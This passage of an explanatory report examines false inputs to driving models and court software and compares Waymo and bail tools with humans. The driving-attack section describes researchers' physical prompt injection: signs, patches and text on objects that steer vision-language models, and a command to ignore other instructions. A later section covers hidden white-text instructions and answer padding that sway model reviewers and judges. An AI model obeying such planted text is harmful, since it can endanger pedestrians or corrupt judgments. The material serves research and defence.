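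*CHAI* tested this on DriveLM, a research driving agent, using photographs of real roads. When people were crossing, DriveLM correctly decided to stop despite a sign that read "Proceed", but it decided to go when the same word appeared in different colours. The researchers therefore used software to search for wording and appearance that worked across many images of a scene. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that the wording mattered most, though nobody yet fully understands why the appearance also matters.

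The same team also misdirected a small robotic car with printed signs placed in a university building. This showed that the attack can work outside photographs and simulation, but not that it would work on a road vehicle in traffic. The team knew the model's task and standing instructions, which someone attacking a car on the road might not.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of what the user has asked the model to do. The researchers tested ten general-purpose models in simulated environments and on a small ground vehicle with a camera. Models were more likely to follow a written command addressed to the name they had been given, so an assistant's name may be worth keeping private.

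The table compares these experiments.

| Study | Change to the scene | Models | Setting | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, 2026 | Patch on a shelter or billboard | Dolphins, OmniDrive, LeapVAD | Simulation | Unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of images, up from 3.8% to 6.3% without the patch |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 2025 | Patch made for another model | Same three | Simulation | 64.7% to 79.4% of images |
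| Kong and colleagues | Camouflage on a vehicle | Dolphins | Simulation | Wrong plan in 78% of cases |
| Burbano and colleagues | Written sign | DriveLM | Photographs of real roads | Up to 81.8% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Printed sign | Vision-language model on a small robotic car | Indoors | At least 87% in the best case |
| Ling and colleagues | Text on everyday objects | Ten general models | Simulation | 70% to 98% |
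| Ling and colleagues | Text on everyday objects | General models on a small ground vehicle | Real-world tests | Over 80% |

None of these experiments used a driving system that is on sale. GPT-4o, one of the models used in the Santa Cruz tests, was a commercial product, but OpenAI did not sell it for driving cars.

The percentages also measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the attacks by danger. A model that gives bad advice in 75% of images might cause a crash on fewer than 75% of approaches, since the car might brake in response to the other 25% or another component might reject the advice. Ling and colleagues say that such models are still too slow for safety-critical control and mostly serve in supporting roles. A misleading sign might therefore be more likely to cause a needless detour than a collision.

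*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack that digitally alters recorded driving videos. The reported success rates on one set of videos ranged from 46% against Dolphins to 84% against Qwen2.5-VL, a general model. An attacker would need access to the car's video feed to do this on the road. The rates also need careful interpretation because the researchers judged success by how much the wording of the model's answer changed. A purely word-based measure could count a harmless change from "slow down" to "reduce speed" as a successful attack, because the two phrases share no words.

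*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted a command into a driving model's text instructions, telling it to ignore everything else and reply with a nonsense word. The command overrode what the camera showed. This attack requires access to the software, for example through a compromised navigation app, and does not involve the scene. A car that accepted only valid driving commands could easily reject a nonsense reply, but an instruction to accelerate would look normal.

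### Training, filtering and independent checks

Robust training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. For each example, the training software first looks for a change that makes the model err, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the change. In the earlier formula, the training procedure changes f to lower L after the attacker has raised it by changing the scene.

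Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack. If the software needs ten passes through the network to find each damaging change, it does about eleven times as much work. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, consider this prohibitive for large vision-language models and add that the method reduces performance on unaltered images. A small loss of accuracy in everyday driving could outweigh the protection against a rare attack.

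Peng and colleagues propose filtering the input instead. Their software classifies each image as clean, altered by a patch, or altered throughout. It greys out a suspected patch before the image reaches the driving model. If it classifies the image as altered throughout, it leaves the image unchanged and adds instructions meant to redirect the model's attention to the task.

Average performance under attack improved modestly, by 3.83% for patches and 1.06% for image-wide changes. The overall improvement of 4.89% that the team reports is the sum of these two figures. An attacker who knows about the filter can also include it in f and search for a pattern that gets past both the filter and the model, so the reported gains do not show how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

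These filters look for unusual patterns, and a neatly printed sign with a short sentence may not be unusual. A car also can't ignore all text, because it has to obey signs such as "Road closed" and boards that road workers hold up. UC Santa Cruz says that defences against written commands are still future work. Its team wants to explore ways to authenticate the text a vehicle reads and to check that an instruction is safe and fits the vehicle's task. A temporary sign put up after a crash would be difficult to authenticate.

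An independent check on the car's path looks more promising. A sign that says "Proceed" may sway a language model, but it does not change the laser pulses that return from a pedestrian. If separate software uses lidar or radar to reject any path that would hit the pedestrian, the attacker has to defeat that sensor too. Waymo's design has this advantage in principle because it combines a fast multi-sensor network with separate path checks. The patch experiments could not test this advantage because they were deliberately limited to models that use only cameras.

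### Attacks on public roads

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which someone used a calculated patch, false laser returns or a written command to make an automated car crash on a public road. Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described here.

The lack of cases is some reassurance, but investigators might not recognise an attack if one happened. They may find a patch still in place, but a laser leaves nothing at the scene. *CHAI* describes an attacker who shows the message on a removable display and deletes it afterwards. Without recordings of the raw sensor data, the result could look like one of the ordinary perception failures these cars already have.

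Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can simply take down the stop sign, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and endangers human drivers too. A pattern calculated to fool the driving system would be more attractive to someone who wanted to affect only automated cars. If it worked on one car, it could also work on the rest of the fleet until the company noticed and sent out a fix.

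## How do false inputs reach a judge or a court's software?

Courts depend on facts and arguments from people who have a stake in the result. Police choose the charge, defendants answer questions about themselves, and lawyers write the briefs that judges read. An input may be false because someone lied or made a mistake, or because a language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words, invented it. Judges in several countries have signed orders that cite invented cases. The evidence on hidden instructions, and on models that decide cases themselves, comes mostly from experiments.

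### Who supplies the answers

The Public Safety Assessment takes its nine facts from records, while some other instruments also use an interview. The people who supply the facts have different reasons to slant them.

| Input | Who supplies it | Possible reason to shade it |
|---|---|---|
| Current charge | Police, then the prosecutor | A serious charge supports detention and leaves room to bargain |
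| Past convictions and missed hearings | Court and police databases | Little, though clerks can mistype an entry or match the wrong person |
| Work, housing and drug use | The defendant | A lower score may mean release or lighter supervision |
| Attitude and behaviour | The interviewer | A high score protects the interviewer from blame if the person reoffends |

These are only incentives, and some can work in reverse. A defendant who wants a place in a treatment programme has a reason to exaggerate his drug use.

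The choice of charge can change a score even when nobody lies. The 22-year-old shoplifter in the earlier bail example had two points towards the violence flag. Suppose he pushed a guard on his way out of the shop. If the police book him for theft, he still has two points. If they book him for robbery, the current offence counts as violent and adds two more, bringing him to the four points that trigger the flag in the scoring grid NACDL published. His age and record are the same in both cases, and either charge might be defensible.

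Interview answers are easier to distort. Suppose a questionnaire flags anyone with 8 points or more. A man has 5 points for his record, 2 for having no regular work and 1 for unstable housing. If he falsely says he works regularly for his cousin, he drops to 6 and avoids the flag. Someone with 12 points would gain nothing from the same lie, because he would still be flagged with 10. People at or just above the cut-off therefore have the most reason to lie.

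*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which the designer sets a rule and people then adjust what the rule takes into account. In essence, a person whose true answers are x will give the answers x′ instead if

f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′)

Here f is how much he values the result of a set of answers, and c is the cost to him of changing those answers, including the risk of punishment. Suppose being flagged leads to 60 days in jail and being caught lying adds another 100. If interviewers detect one lie in five, lying spares him 48 days on average and adds 20. If they ask for a payslip and detect four in five, lying spares him 12 days and adds 80.

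This kind of lying could easily go unnoticed in a validation study. Suppose that, if everyone answered truthfully, 300 people would score below the cut-off for a flag and 100 would score just above it, and that 20% of the first group and 50% of the second are later rearrested. If 40 of the 100 lie to get below the cut-off, and they are typical of their group, the rearrest rate among people without a flag rises only from 20% to about 24%, even though 20 of those who lied to avoid a flag are rearrested.

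### Secret weights and a wrong answer

A company can make lying harder by keeping secret the weight its software gives each answer, since defendants then don't know which answers matter most. But secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. *Code of Silence* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, gives an example. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016, despite his strong record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him high risk. Rodríguez found that an evaluator had wrongly answered yes to a question about disciplinary problems, but he couldn't show the board how much the answer had mattered because the company treated the weights as a trade secret.

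One wrong answer in one man's file is too little evidence to estimate how common such errors are, but it shows why a person may need more than access to the questionnaire to contest a score.

### The same file, scored for different sides

Two honest interviewers may also score the same person differently, especially if they know which side asked for the score. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

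The gap between the two sides' experts was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires judgements about personality, than on Static-99R, which relies mostly on facts such as age and past offences. The files were identical and the researchers assigned each expert to a side, so the gap can't be due to lawyers choosing sympathetic experts. It might be wider in real cases, where lawyers can choose them. Court staff who work for neither side should have less reason to favour one.

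This is a good argument for inputs such as age and convictions, which leave little room for interpretation. But a score built only from them doesn't change when someone finds work or stops drinking. Asking for documents is a reasonable compromise, though a person with a cash job or no lease may then look riskier than he is.

Records can be wrong too. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They used software to find all the simple decision rules that fitted each magistrate's rulings well. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings could not be reproduced by any of those rules.

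The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings. Every one involved a data-entry or form error, a charge from outside the county that was missing from the data, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. Hearings normally bring up details that aren't in the data, so the figures don't give an error rate for the records. The study did not test a risk score, but a score that draws on the same kind of county data would have the same gaps. If the 22-year-old's pending charge were in another county and staff missed it, his total for new criminal arrest would fall from seven to four.

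### Invented cases in signed orders

A judge can cite almost anything in an order, unlike a risk score, which uses a fixed list of inputs. A language model can easily produce a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist, because citations follow a regular pattern of party names, volume, page and year. Lawyers call this a hallucination.

Some legal research tools first search a database of real documents and give the results to the model. This helps, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better.

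The best-documented judicial error appeared in a July 2025 order by the federal judge Henry Wingate, which temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The appeals court found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI research tool, on an early draft, which the court then published by mistake.

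The state pointed out errors two days after the order. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, removed the original from public view and called the inaccuracies clerical. The new version still cited an appeals case that does not exist. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction Wingate had later issued and sent the case to another judge, objecting both to the invented material and to his reading of Supreme Court precedents. It imposed no sanction.

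Another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew a decision that contained made-up citations. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Neals has since adopted a written ban on AI drafting. Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate's rule protects better against invented cases, because there is no case to print. But invented plaintiffs and declarations would still get through unless the reviewer also compared the draft with the case file.

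### When a party writes the judge's order

American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, and may sign it with few changes. False material generated by a language model can therefore appear in an order even if court staff never used the model.

In a Georgia murder case, Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to write the briefs against her and a proposed order denying her request, and did not check the citations. The trial judge issued an order that was largely the prosecutor's work, and at least nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the state's Supreme Court threw out the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. It also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six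 months.

The court had still not ruled on the merits of the appeal by Payne, who was serving a life sentence. The false citations delayed a decision on whether she should have a new trial, though they may not have changed the outcome.

Georgia had an earlier case of this kind, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which Watkins (2025) cancelled an order that had relied on non-existent cases to reject a woman's attempt to reopen her divorce, and penalised her former husband's lawyer. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the state's Court of Appeals dealt with another order that a party's lawyer had drafted, and called the latest failure of this practice "regrettable".

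The opposing lawyer is supposed to catch these errors but may not. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* describes a California dispute over access to a dog, in which nobody noticed until too late that a court order rested partly on invented cases.

Checking a few citations is a weak safeguard. If an order has 30 citations and nine are false, a judge who checks three at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. Comparing the order with the winning side's brief does not help either, because the same invented cases may appear in both, as they did in Payne's case.

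Courts disagree about what to do when a ruling reaches the right result but its citations are wrong. A South African acting judge's ruling on where two children should go to school contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. Three appeal judges let the result stand because they thought it was correct. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers, but made no finding on whether the acting judge had used AI. Repeating the hearing would have taken more of the family's time. But a parent who loses because of a ruling that relies on fictitious cases has good reason to doubt that the judge considered the actual case law.

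Most judicial use of AI probably leaves no such trace. More than 60% of the federal judges who answered a Northwestern University survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Judges who use such tools may have been more willing to respond. The figures cover any judicial work, so the share of judges who let a model draft their rulings could be lower.

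### Counting fabricated authorities

Worldwide counts usually come from a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, but it also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 in late December 2025, so the count roughly tripled in under ten months.

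Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The real number of filings with invented authorities must be higher, since a false citation that nobody notices never enters the database. The growth could reflect more use of AI, more careful checking by courts, or both. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and get right, so the count can't give an error rate.

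Some of these errors affect people's liberty. The Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) reported that prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents with AI errors in four felony cases within two months in late 2025. One case involved a petition to release a man from jail. A former prosecutor who handled three of the cases said her supervisor had urged staff to use AI without a policy or training. The office said its audit found no wider pattern. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Rips DOJ Goons Over Embarrassing Blunder* reported that the Justice Department cited an appeals ruling that does not exist in an immigration detention case.

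False citations take up a court's time even when a judge catches them. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this*, a South Korean judge explains that courts could once trust what a brief said but now have to check first whether each precedent is real. A court may need an hour to rule out eight false citations that a lawyer generated in seconds.

### Experiments in which models decide cases

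Researchers have also given language models whole cases to decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They used four versions of the case, varying whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent and whether the file made the defendant look sympathetic, so they could measure the effect of each change separately.

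GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy, while the judges had done the opposite. The model may therefore be harder to sway with a touching but legally irrelevant story, though one simulated appeal can't show that this holds in general. Its reliance on precedent also makes invented precedents more dangerous.

Other irrelevant facts do affect models. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave several models a short text by an imaginary defendant, written in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often and, in a hypothetical murder case, chose the death penalty for them more often. The text contained no evidence about the crime, and the models had almost no other information, so the effect might be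 smaller with a full case file.

Irrelevant facts can influence human judges too. Buckland cites studies linking rulings to meal breaks, the weather and the results of local sports teams.

A model may also give different answers to the same legal question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 questions based on real disputes, repeating each question word for word with the randomness setting at its minimum. Every model sometimes named different winners when given the same question. Human consistency is also poor. In Harris County, different magistrates reached the same ruling only about 55% of the time, though their cases were similar rather than identical.

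A lawyer who knows which model a court uses can exploit its instability by testing different wordings in private. If each rewording of a weak argument has an independent 20% chance of changing the model's answer in a close case, a lawyer who tests ten versions has an 89% chance of finding at least one that does. A judge who reads only the final brief would see no sign of the rejected drafts. Researchers can find patches that fool a car's camera by similarly testing many versions.

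### Padding and hidden text

More direct attempts to influence a model have worked in tests outside the courts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained lists and lengthened them by repeating the lists in other words. When asked to compare the longer answers with the originals, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude wrongly preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Stronger models can evidently resist some tricks, though all three models tested are now old.

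Hidden text is a form of prompt injection, like the roadside signs that misdirected driving models. An author types an instruction in tiny white letters on a white page. A human reader sees a blank margin, but software that extracts the text passes the instruction to the model with the rest of the document.

*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hidden text on models that review scientific papers. The text led the models to give higher ratings, which agreed less with those of human reviewers. In a simulation, manipulating 5% of the reviews could push 12% of papers out of the top 30%, so honest authors could lose their places to others.

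A court program that summarises briefs or sorts petitions by urgency could have the same weakness, because it also reads documents written by interested parties. But none of the court decisions described above involved hidden instructions. A lawyer who hid instructions in a brief would leave evidence in a file that the other side also receives, and could lose the right to practise. A prisoner who writes his own petition risks less professionally, but he may have to file it on paper.

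Courts can remove much of the danger by converting each page to an image and extracting the text from that image, so that the model receives roughly what a person can see. This would not protect against visible text that is false or worded to sway the model.

### Synthetic recordings as evidence

Someone can also fabricate the evidence itself. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Her voice was flat, her face was blurred, and her expressions repeated. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake, a synthetic recording that imitates a real person. She dismissed the case in September 2025.

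The fake that the court caught was a crude one. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports an experiment with better imitations. Listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the same person as the real one about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A judge who relies on listening alone could therefore accept many good fakes. Courts usually have other clues, such as the original file, the device that recorded it and a witness who can answer questions under oath.

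Software can also distort a genuine recording. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defendant in a triple-murder case offered a phone video that an editor had sharpened with AI. Such software adds pixels based on what similar images usually contain, so a blurred object in someone's hand may gain a clear shape that the camera never recorded. The judge refused to let the jury see the enhanced version.

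A synthetic video can be shown in court without any intent to deceive. At a sentencing in Arizona in 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting, played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed his killer. Everyone knew that the video was artificial and that his sister had written the words. The judge praised it and sentenced the man to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested. It is impossible to tell from one case whether the video affected the sentence.

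Fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla that was using the company's Autopilot driver assistance, his family sued and cited recorded statements by Elon Musk about what the system could do. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were authentic, arguing that Musk, like many public figures, was often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called that argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had actually said, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

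## Do these systems decide better than people?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. The evidence about bail is weaker and mixed. A prediction model did better than judges in a simulation with New York data, but the Public Safety Assessment did worse than judges in a Wisconsin trial.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. Its researchers built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused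 them.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injury | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% |

The first three rows of counts are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are rough and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count, not for errors in the benchmark.

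The top row depends on just three crashes. Waymo includes a crash in that row only if a police report confirms the severity, and it lists a case as unknown when it can't get the report in time. Three more such crashes would double Waymo's rate but still leave it about 90% below the benchmark.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the data outsiders need to repeat the calculation, and its methods have passed peer review. Its 2025 journal article covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

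The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police records from the same urban areas in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that had not yet completed peer review. They took the mileage from Waymo but decided for themselves which crashes to count. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Based on Waymo's 64 such crashes, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

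IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very weak evidence, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate, there would be two or three crashes over that distance.

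The gap between the two estimates is harder to dismiss in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Part of the gap may come from the different outcomes measured, since IIHS also found a larger reduction for injuries (81% across all cities) than for crashes in general. The benchmarks probably matter too. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive and where people crash more often. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but the size of the reduction it reports depends on how well the adjustment works.

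### Which crashes to count

Until June 2025, companies had to report any driverless car collision that caused even slight damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely call the police about such a bump, and NHTSA estimates that they fail to report 32% of crashes with injuries. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records of human drivers' crashes would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is.

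Waymo accounts for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor incidents from the driverless side. They read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its doors. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes, from all companies, were reportable or might be. These judgments are subjective, and the companies wrote the descriptions. But two quite different methods both give Waymo a much lower rate, so reporting rules are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

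A simpler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, police record one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo car travels 100 miles and hits a human driver, Waymo's record shows one crash in 100 miles. Waymo would appear twice as dangerous, although every car crashed after the same distance. A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles on both sides. The United States had about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, compared with 1.9 crashes.

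Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because a Waymo car between trips has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes of driverless cars from all companies that were serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes between human drivers. When only driverless cars with a passenger were counted, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

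This affects injury rates, but it can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

Jang also found that driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles much less often than they were rear-ended, about 12 times for every 100. If the cars caused others to hit them by braking abruptly, this ratio would make them look safer than they are. IIHS provides some reassurance, because it found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones.

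### Better than which drivers, and where?

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers, and many old cars. It is the right comparison for judging the effect of replacing ordinary driving with Waymo trips. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, and nobody records how many miles such people drive.

Insurance data address part of this objection. In studies with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims for damage and injury to other people. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

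The results apply only to the roads Waymo used. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day and excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed construction lanes.

Crash rates leave out errors that don't cause a crash, such as when a car enters a closed lane where workers are standing but hits nothing. Waymo's cars also sometimes signal remote staff for help in confusing situations, so their crash rates measure the whole service, not the software alone.

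### Why deaths take so many miles to compare

About 1.1 to 1.4 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Because deaths are so rare, a meaningful comparison of automated vehicles with human drivers requires an enormous amount of driving.

Let E be the number of events that human drivers would have over some distance. Luck typically moves this count up or down by about √E. If a fleet is safer by a fraction r, it will have rE fewer events, and we can distinguish that difference from luck only when it exceeds about 2√E. Rearranging gives E > 4/r². To detect a fleet that is 50% safer, the distance must be long enough for human drivers to have about 16 events, or about 100 if the fleet is 20% safer.

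The table turns this into miles, with the death rate rounded to one per 100 million.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | If 20% safer | If 50% safer | If 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 4.06 | 25 million | 4 million | 1.5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 480 million | 76 million | 30 million |
| Death | 0.01 | 10 billion | 1.6 billion | 625 million |

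Even if Waymo has cut deaths by 80%, it would need more than twice its current mileage to show it. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 7% chance of covering 271 million miles without a death. The national death rate includes freeways and country roads, so a proper comparison would need a local rate.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and counts them with serious injuries for now. It also reports that, in a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a company's simulation of a small area, so the serious-injury figures are better evidence.

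The arithmetic is valid only if the fleet's risk stays roughly constant. A software update could introduce a fault in every car, and years of safe driving with the old version would then be a poor guide to the risk of the new one.

### Other companies

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. Of the police-reportable crashes that IIHS identified, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies, according to Carrier Management (2026). These counts include cars with a human supervisor, and they can't show which company was safest because they don't account for how many miles each company drove.

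American law doesn't require companies to publish their mileage, so Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates. For example, single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often. Waymo also accounted for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in the study, so the findings are weak evidence about its competitors.

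### Testing a model against judges

Researchers can count a driver's crashes whether the driver is a person or a computer, but they can't count all the mistakes in bail decisions because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, use the random assignment of cases to judges to avoid part of this problem. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss court. Researchers then have the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If six of those ten had missed court, 14 of the remaining 80 would have missed court, two fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

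Nobody has to guess the outcomes in this test, because the lenient judge released all 90 people. But the test can only show what happens when a model jails more people than a lenient judge does.

Comparisons between judges and algorithms can also suffer from what Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted payoff bias. A judge may correctly estimate that a defendant is likely to miss court, but release her because jail would leave her children without a carer. Compared with the predictions of a model that covers only missed hearings, this decision would look like a mistake. The problem is worst in sentencing, where judges also consider blame, remorse and what punishment the crime deserves. It is smaller for bail, where the legal question is usually about a narrower set of risks.

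### The New York simulation

Jon Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues dealt with both problems in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. State law directed judges to focus on whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past cases, then simulated what would have happened if it had decided who went to jail.

If the model jailed as many people as the judges had, it could cut crime by up to 24.7%. If it instead allowed as much crime as the judges had, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. A court couldn't have both gains in full. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, so the first result doesn't imply an equal fall in offences such as robbery. But the model also did better than the judges on rearrest and violence, and could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

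The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

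A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. This suggests that the judges' inconsistency was part of the problem, because such a model learns a judge's usual approach and leaves out much of the variation from case to case.

The simulation is strong evidence that better prediction was possible in New York. It is weaker evidence about what a court would gain in practice, because no judge had to use the model and some results depend on assumptions about people whom every judge jailed.

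Ashesh Rambachan (2024) used the same data but assumed less about what the judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Strictness alone doesn't count as a mistake, because a strict judge and a lenient one may both predict well but disagree about how much risk to accept. The estimate doesn't show that the other judges predicted well.

Rambachan also found that replacing judges' decisions with a model's was clearly better only in the kinds of case where judges made systematic mistakes. When the model replaced every decision, whether the result was better depended on how a policymaker weighed jailing people against preventing misconduct. This conclusion is more cautious than the headline figures from New York, and it rests on weaker assumptions.

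### The Public Safety Assessment against judges

Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which makes it a more typical court instrument than the New York model. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) tested it with data from an experiment in Wisconsin, where judges could release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash payment. The researchers compared the instrument's recommendations with the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them.

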